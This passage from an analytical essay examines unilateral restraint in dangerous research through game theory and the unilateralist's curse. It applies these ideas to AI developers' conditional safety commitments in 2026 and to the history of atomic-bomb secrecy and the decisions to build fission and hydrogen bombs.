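The 40-day estimate also fails if the groups learn from each other. A group that would have published useful partial results slows the other nine by stopping, so its restraint delays the discovery by more than 40 days. But if all ten share everything and any one of them could finish the remaining work just as fast alone, losing one group causes no delay. The constant rate is another simplification, because real groups make progress. If the leader is a month from success and everyone else is two years away, the leader's restraint could delay the discovery by nearly two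 years.

Some dangers don't depend on who is first. If ten laboratories keep a lethal virus and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 9.6 per cent. If one laboratory destroys its stock, that chance falls to 8.6 per cent, even if the other nine keep theirs. The claim that restraint works only when it is widely adopted is much weaker for such accidents than for knowledge that can spread from a single source.

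### Two games

Laboratories may all prefer that everyone stop and still fail to stop. Whether they stop depends largely on what each would do if it knew the others had. In the tables below, two laboratories, A and B, can each abstain from a project or proceed with it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The figures are invented, and the first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

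| Prisoner's dilemma | B abstains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each laboratory gains 1 unit by proceeding, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

The second game is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The only change is that proceeding alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the laboratory would face the danger it had created.

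| Assurance game | B abstains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A proceeds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Laboratory A now does best by doing whatever B does, so it should abstain if it thinks B is more likely than not to abstain. Both laboratories can still proceed, but only because neither trusts the other to abstain.

Verification can solve the assurance game without punishment. If inspectors show A that B has closed its project, A has a reason to close its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, A learns from the same report only that it can have the prize to itself. Verification helps there if breaking an agreement is punished. Suppose a laboratory that proceeds while the other abstains is penalized 2 units. If inspectors always catch it, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, which turns the first table into the second. Breaking the agreement is still unprofitable as long as inspectors catch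 it more than half the time.

A conditional promise, such as "I will stop if you do", works in a similar way. In the assurance game, each laboratory wants to keep the promise once the other has stopped, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither does. Repeating the dilemma can make the promise worth keeping. Suppose each laboratory abstains until the other proceeds, and then proceeds in every later round. Cheating gains 1 unit in the first round but loses 2 in every later one, so keeping the promise is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This may work for a yearly decision about which experiments to fund, but it is less likely to work for a discovery so powerful that the winner need not worry about what the loser does next.

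Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If A promises to stop after B has stopped, and B promises to stop after A has, both can continue forever without breaking their word. They need to agree to stop on the same date, or one of them has to go first with a small step that the other can check and match.

Someone who makes the pre-emptive argument says that she would rather nobody made a discovery, but that she must make it before a rival does. She is describing an assurance game, so she should welcome a reliable agreement that both will stop. If she rejects one, she may doubt that anyone could verify it, or she may want the discovery for other reasons, such as credit, profit or power.

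### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can also break down among people who want the same outcome. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine vaccine researchers who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a risky step to be taken too often when any one of many well-meaning agents can take it alone.

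Bostrom and colleagues give the wild rabbit as one real example. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced it. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. They also cite the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

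Their model has *N* agents, each of whom wants to go ahead only if a project's true value, *V*\*, is positive. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each agent makes an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. If the project is harmful, an agent wrongly thinks it worthwhile when her error is larger than −*V*\*, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The chance that all *N* agents correctly hold back is *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

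1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

The table applies this formula to errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Agents able to act | *V*\* = −0.5 | *V*\* = −1 | *V*\* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

When *V*\* is −1, one agent makes the mistake 16 per cent of the time, but with four agents the chance that somebody makes it is about 50 per cent. The agents in this model aren't selfish, and they are as likely to underestimate the project as to overestimate it. The risk rises with more agents because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer to it.

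The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make restraint work through wide adoption, because an agreement that takes effect only when every laboratory signs can be blocked by the laboratory that favors it least.

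### Correcting for the curse

A rational agent can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. She asks how good the project would be if hers were the highest estimate, since only then would her decision to go ahead make the difference. Bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often the person who has overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when the true values of possible projects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in agents' estimates have the same spread. If there is only one agent, she should go ahead when her estimate is above 0. With two agents, the best threshold is 0.54 for each, and with four it is 1.

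For four agents and a project with a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The higher threshold rarely stops a good project. If the true value is +1, at least one of the four will still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

These benefits also depend on how many agents take part. The chance that someone launches the harmful project is 50 per cent if none of the four agents adopts the higher threshold, 42 per cent if one does, 32 per cent if two do, 21 per cent if three do and 9 per cent if all four do. As in the delay example, partial adoption helps, and each additional agent who joins helps more than the last.

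The calculation is too demanding for most real decisions, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a broader principle of conformity. It applies to agents who are trying to serve the common good and could each undertake or block a project alone. Under the principle, they should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the bias the curse would otherwise produce.

They describe several ways to follow the principle. The agents can first share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be impossible when the evidence is the dangerous information. They can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, they could defer to existing laws or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go and act on the likely result. Even a rule that the tallest agent decides would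 remove the bias, because the tallest agent is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. But it would leave the decision to one fallible person, and few people would accept it.

A vote raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, the result may favour the project, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. People who would have to live with the project's effects may also deserve a say. There is also a case for excluding some of those able to act. If four countries agree to be bound by a vote on geoengineering and a fifth plans to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair for the fifth to influence the other four. Pierce (2012), in *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, similarly challenges proposals for deciding what people ought not to know, asking who should decide, whose interests should guide the decision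 and whether such restrictions could work.

### What the curse means for the pre-emptive argument

The curse gives some support to the inevitability premise. If five well-meaning groups could make a discovery whose true value is −1, and one of them refuses to consider it, there is still a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead. With 20 other groups, the chance is 97 per cent. So as the number of groups grows, each should be more cautious, but one group's caution is less likely to prevent the discovery. People who are careless, or who aren't trying to serve the common good, would make the discovery even more likely.

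But the model assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. If it does, as the first-discoverer premise holds, a group could agree that a discovery is harmful and still think it should be the one to make it.

A version of the curse may affect that judgement as well. Suppose several equally careful laboratories each estimate, with some error, how much safer the discovery would be in their own hands. The one that most overestimates its advantage will be the keenest to go first. Since at most one laboratory can be the safest, a laboratory that believes it is the safest should ask before starting whether the others would agree, given the same evidence.

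### Is unilateral action mostly good?

Institutions already manage many cases of the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument in theory but doubts it matters everywhere in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to find such problems. A market society also needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas will fail. And a city that wanted to geoengineer the climate would probably face long international negotiations first.

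Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Societies are often unprepared for rare disasters, and there is little evidence to settle disagreements about how likely they are. His example is research that gives influenza viruses new abilities. Defenders of this research relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. His example of poor regulation is lead in petrol, because governments in the 1920s had few ways to detect and control pollution. Dangerous knowledge often meets more than one of these conditions, so his reply makes little difference in most cases where people make the pre-emptive argument.

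A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further. It credits a great deal of progress to people who acted without general approval, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the loss of money or promotion already put strong pressure on people to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. The post recommends arguing against risky projects by pointing to specific harms. It also claims that in fields that need particular caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.

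In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. In reply, they suggested that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that humanity may have been lucky. They also suggested that the curse may once have balanced an excessive respect for authority. In that case, removing the curse helps only if the excessive respect has gone too. They think this respect may have weakened in modern science, which rewards originality and being first.

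They also worry that conformity could help powerful groups that already do harm. Mafia bosses would find it easier to run a cartel if each was willing to defer to the others. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had followed an imaginary vote among those people, he would have kept quiet, but he might still have leaked the papers if the vote had included the American public.

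The historical examples are a good reason not to apply the principle to every unpopular idea, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous discoveries. A hospital that found handwashing useless could have stopped, whereas nobody can take back the design of a weapon. The post's claim that well-meaning people are a minor factor in dangerous fields is also doubtful, since they were among the people Esvelt worried about with gene drives. One commenter on the post offers a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would leave scientists free to disagree but make it harder for them to act alone.

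### What do I owe if others don't comply?

Suppose ten laboratories ought to stop and only mine is willing to. A rule consequentialist judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Bostrom and colleagues think such rules would probably include a norm against acting alone. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), evaluates rules by imagining that about 90 per cent of people accept them. If nine of the ten laboratories in the delay example accepted a rule against making the discovery, the average wait for it would rise from one year to ten, so the rule may be worth having even if one laboratory breaks it.

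This doesn't settle whether I should follow the rule when almost nobody else does. My restraint would delay the discovery by 40 days, and if the others are reckless it might make the outcome worse. One of Hooker's rules requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. A laboratory could use that exception to defend making the discovery first. But if ten laboratories may each decide whether a disaster is close enough to justify going ahead, the most alarmed one will decide for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse again. So the exception needs a demanding standard of evidence, or someone other than the laboratory to judge whether it applies.

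Donald Regan, a legal philosopher, offered a different answer in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). He imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. The outcome is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Regan concluded that people should look for others willing to cooperate, work out the best joint plan given how the non-cooperators will behave, and do their part in it.

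On this view, two laboratories that would both be willing to stop should not each continue only because the other does. Nor should a laboratory act as if everyone were cooperating when some are not. If six of the ten laboratories are willing to stop, they can do so together and raise the average wait to two and a half years. They might do even more good by using their scientists to build defences against whatever the other four discover. But if nobody else is willing, I should do whatever has the best consequences, and Regan's view gives me no new objection to the permission premise.

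In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that the duty to help others should not demand more of a person when others don't do their share than it would if everyone did. For example, if ten people should each give £100 to rescue a stranger and five refuse, the other five need not give £200 each. If every laboratory stops a line of dangerous research, each loses the benefits of that research but none falls behind. A laboratory that stops alone may also lose funding and staff to its rivals, and Murphy's reasoning suggests that it need not bear this extra loss.

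But Murphy is discussing the duty to help others, which differs from the duty not to endanger them. A driver isn't entitled to speed through a village just because other drivers do, even if keeping to the limit makes him late. Likewise, if a laboratory would wrongfully endanger people by going ahead, other laboratories' misconduct does not weaken its duty to stop. Murphy's argument applies to a laboratory only if its restraint is a way of helping others that requires sacrifice. Even then, the argument limits how much the laboratory must sacrifice but gives it no reason to race.

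### AI developers' conditional promises in 2026

AI developers have recently tied their own restraint to their rivals' conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that promise in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

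Anthropic goes further than the wide-adoption claim by arguing that one developer's restraint could make the world less safe. This argument also requires a form of the first-discoverer premise. In its new policy, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

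The policy does contain conditional promises about models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The second promise suits an assurance game, but because it depends on evidence about every such competitor, a single one that is secretive or careless could release Anthropic from it.

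Neither promise covers a close race against rivals with weak safeguards, the situation in which people are most likely to use the pre-emptive argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic giving personal views, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The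 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers saw a broken commitment, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. Their reaction matters because a conditional promise influences a rival only if the rival believes it.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories write that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They want to make a joint slowdown possible, which is the recommended course under the hopeful reading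 of the wide-adoption claim, but they don't call for an immediate one.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone. This view fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a race and no one wants to hold back alone. The difference would appear only after the others had slowed down, when a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to speed up again.

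Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of these companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. Competition with each other and with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles.

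Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. They then agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors who share their findings could help companies trust each other. But these milestones are about monitoring models and don't limit how fast anyone develops them.

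On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed a central stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted time to strengthen the model's safeguards and said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work.

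The announcement is evidence that a developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't show that AI development as a whole slowed, since that depends on what Anthropic's rivals did during that time. Amodei said that only a law could ensure wide compliance, and proposed principles for American federal legislation. Such a law could bind all American developers, but it would not by itself restrain a developer in China.

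## The atomic bomb as a test of both arguments

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep dangerous knowledge from Nazi Germany by not publishing it. When that failed, some of them helped build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Historians can now compare what the physicists believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing.

### Szilard's secrecy scheme

Late in 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the nuclei of uranium atoms, a process called fission. If fission released enough neutrons, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Suppose each fission causes *k* more, so that a single fission leads to *k*^*n* in the *n*th round. If *k* is less than 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the eightieth round alone contains about 10^24 fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons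 escape and some nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting, so a chain reaction needs well over one new neutron per fission.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. On 2 February 1939, he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that it might become necessary to stop publishing on fission. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything.

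In March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University found that fission released about two neutrons. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he went along with the majority, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. They then learned that Joliot-Curie's group had published that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number was still secret, and that Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy because Columbia could read his results but he could not read Columbia's.

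Szilard and his friends cabled a detailed plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Szilard's group brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but agreed to try.

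The French called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news release seemed to have revealed the discovery. Szilard answered that the release described a different, harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, says that leading American and British physicists agreed to the plan and Joliot-Curie refused. Weart's account helps explain the refusal. Weeks had passed without the promised cable. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and he had not mentioned secrecy. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. The French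 found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they expected Germany and the Soviet Union to obtain the manuscripts anyway.

The French were wrong about how much support Szilard's plan had. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible to them, which suggests an assurance game that failed because one player did not know what the others were willing to do. But the French also had something to gain by publishing, because they wanted money to develop nuclear power and feared losing it if others published first. The plan protected their claim to a discovery but gave them no public success to show a funder. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they were right about the kind they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

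The paper prompted George Thomson in Britain to begin experiments and to decide to warn his government. In Germany, it led one physicist to write to the education ministry and, separately, two other scientists to write to the War Office. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. The French estimate was higher, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was, while Columbia's was lower, which made it look barely possible.

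It is uncertain whether silence in Paris would have delayed the German programme for long. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, found that the prospect of a bomb was already common knowledge. Other physicists were also finding the neutrons. Weart says that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, but the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat detected them in Warsaw early in 1939. Someone else would almost certainly have made this discovery within months, though it is less certain that three German scientists would still have written to their government that April.

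### The papers that Americans withheld

Szilard kept trying to keep research from being published after the war began. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. An American government committee on uranium left censorship to the scientists.

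In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to organise it. As head of a National Research Council subcommittee, he asked journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and expected to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, American fission research was completely censored, although the country was not at war and its government took no part. Breit had an official position that Szilard lacked, and the defeat of France had changed people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

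The secret that may have mattered most was that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slower neutrons are more likely to split uranium. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption in spring 1940, and Szilard wanted to withhold the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later made the same measurement, got a figure that was much too high and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart concludes that publishing the American value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

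Other historians, including Mark Walker, are more doubtful. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the measurement and told the army. Its officials seem to have preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have been expensive. If so, the American figure would only have confirmed what they already had reason to believe. Even a working reactor would have been only the start of a large industrial project. The secrecy also affected researchers in Britain, a friendly country, who likewise came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

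The main discoveries of this period differed in how soon someone in another country repeated them:

| Discovery, not published at the time | Who made it | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon is a good moderator | Fermi and Anderson, United States, spring 1940 | German scientists measured it wrongly within a year |
| A reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element | Louis Turner, United States, May 1940 | Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached a similar idea in Germany in July 1940 |
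| A bomb needs kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, not tons of uranium | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Britain, spring 1940 | Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated 10 kilograms in the Soviet Union in 1941 |

Turner's new element was plutonium, and Weart thinks Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. Weizsäcker's report makes that less likely. The Soviet calculation was not fully independent, because it used a method that Peierls had published. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), with a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, Peierls had wondered at the time whether to publish the method.

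The silence was also evidence of a bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. It is unclear how much his letter influenced the Soviet government.

### The decision to build

By summer 1939 Szilard had turned from keeping the knowledge secret to making sure Germany would not be alone in using it. He drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, the letter warned of German research and urged an American effort to counter it. The warning was sound, since Germany had physicists capable of the work and its army set up a uranium project that September.

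Rotblat took longer to decide. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that the idea of a bomb came to him in February 1939, and that he tried to push it out of his mind because such work was no job for a scientist. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. After Germany invaded Poland, he began experiments in Liverpool. He wanted the bomb "in order that it should not be used", because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. (Bostrom and colleagues treat his decision to tell British colleagues as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse.)

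Rotblat's argument depended only on there being a real chance of a German bomb. If a German monopoly would have done 100 units of harm and an Allied bomb had an expected harm of 20, building the Allied bomb was the better choice as long as Germany had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. Nobody could confidently have put the chance lower than that in 1939 or 1940. The weaker part of his argument was deterrence. Underwood (2009) writes in *Joseph Rotblat* that Rotblat later thought deterrence would have failed, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. If so, the Allies could have retaliated for an attack on London, but their bomb would not have prevented it.

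The German programme never became large. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he would need, and Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious about a bomb. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had seen an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole programme. Historians still dispute whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, did not want to build the bomb or never tried hard to find out what it required. In the same summer that Germany decided against an industrial effort, the American army took over what became the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The Americans did not know that from then on they were racing a programme that was no longer trying to build a bomb in time for the war.

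### When the reason disappeared

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, early in 1944. The size of the project convinced him almost at once that Germany, under attack and with far fewer resources to spare, could not be close to building a bomb. He stayed because he still could not rule out a German shortcut.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and was not near one. In terms of the example above, the chance of German success had fallen from well over 20 per cent to almost nothing, so the reasoning that had justified starting the work now supported ending it.

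In March of that year, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say at a dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, according to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, the enemy he had joined the project to stop. He asked to leave when he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

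He later gave reasons why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

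Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to keep working on the bomb, but it had nothing to do with a rival's bomb, since nobody thought Japan was about to build one. A scientist who joined because she feared a German bomb and stayed to help defeat Japan had adopted a new argument, which needed its own defence. She would have had to ask, for example, whether Japan might surrender without the bomb.

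The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had not asked himself any such question. He had joined because of the danger from Germany, which he thought was a good reason. He called it immoral that he then forgot the reason, and so did not think to reconsider his work when Germany surrendered. He might have decided to continue if he had, but instead he kept acting on a belief about a rival after it had stopped being true.

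Secrecy made it harder for others to reconsider. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The officials who knew most about Germany's failure were also the most committed to finishing the bomb. Scientists in such a project can't check for themselves whether its main justification still applies, so they have to trust their superiors to tell them when it doesn't.

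Groves's remark suggests that people can also keep making the argument after the evidence for it is gone, by naming a new rival. In 1944 a Soviet bomb was a reasonable long-term worry, but the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work.

### Did the American bomb speed up the Soviet one?

Soviet intelligence learned about the Allied work early. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow the British government's secret MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was possible and might take two or three years. The Soviet government did not act on it at first. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap.

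Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. The New York Review of Books reports that intelligence about German nuclear work, together with the MAUD report, had made him think seriously about resuming research. News of other countries' programmes thus helped start the Soviet one, which fits the earlier point about self-fulfilling forecasts. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, passed stolen ideas to his colleagues as if they were his own. But news alone did not start a race. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's book, says that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

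After the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium in East Germany. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos.

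Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports some estimates of about two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* agrees that Soviet scientists could have built the bomb themselves, but adds that they might have made the kind of mistake that thwarted the Germans. Besides the help from espionage, a Soviet team in Germany found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first reactor.

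These estimates compare the real world with one in which the Americans built the bomb but kept its design secret. They don't cover the case in which the Americans never built one. Stalin would then have had no proof from Hiroshima that a bomb worked, and no American weapon to match. The delay could have been much longer than two years, but no historian can measure it. Soviet physicists already understood chain reactions, and Stalin had started a project before anybody had a bomb, so the Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually.

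The Americans were also unsure how long their lead would last. Groves expected it to last 20 years. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, one 1946 estimate was that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb. In 1948 the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton expected the Soviets to need at least four more years, and said he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. The lead lasted four years and six weeks. Anyone planning to use it to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons had less time than Groves believed, and the negotiations that took place failed.

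### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led to a secret American debate about a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super, uses a fission bomb to heat light nuclei until they fuse. Adding fuel makes the explosion larger, and the only limit on its size is the difficulty of delivering the bomb. Edward Teller, its leading advocate, had already applied the inevitability premise to it in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

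In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed one, although it gave a concerted attempt a better than even chance of success within five years. The committee still wanted more material for fission bombs and more work on tactical ones.

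Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that forgoing it would limit war by example. They answered the pre-emptive argument by saying that it was not certain the Soviet Union would build such a bomb within a decade, that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be a comparable means of retaliation. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The damaged area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100, so about 100 atomic bombs could damage as much area as the largest Super.

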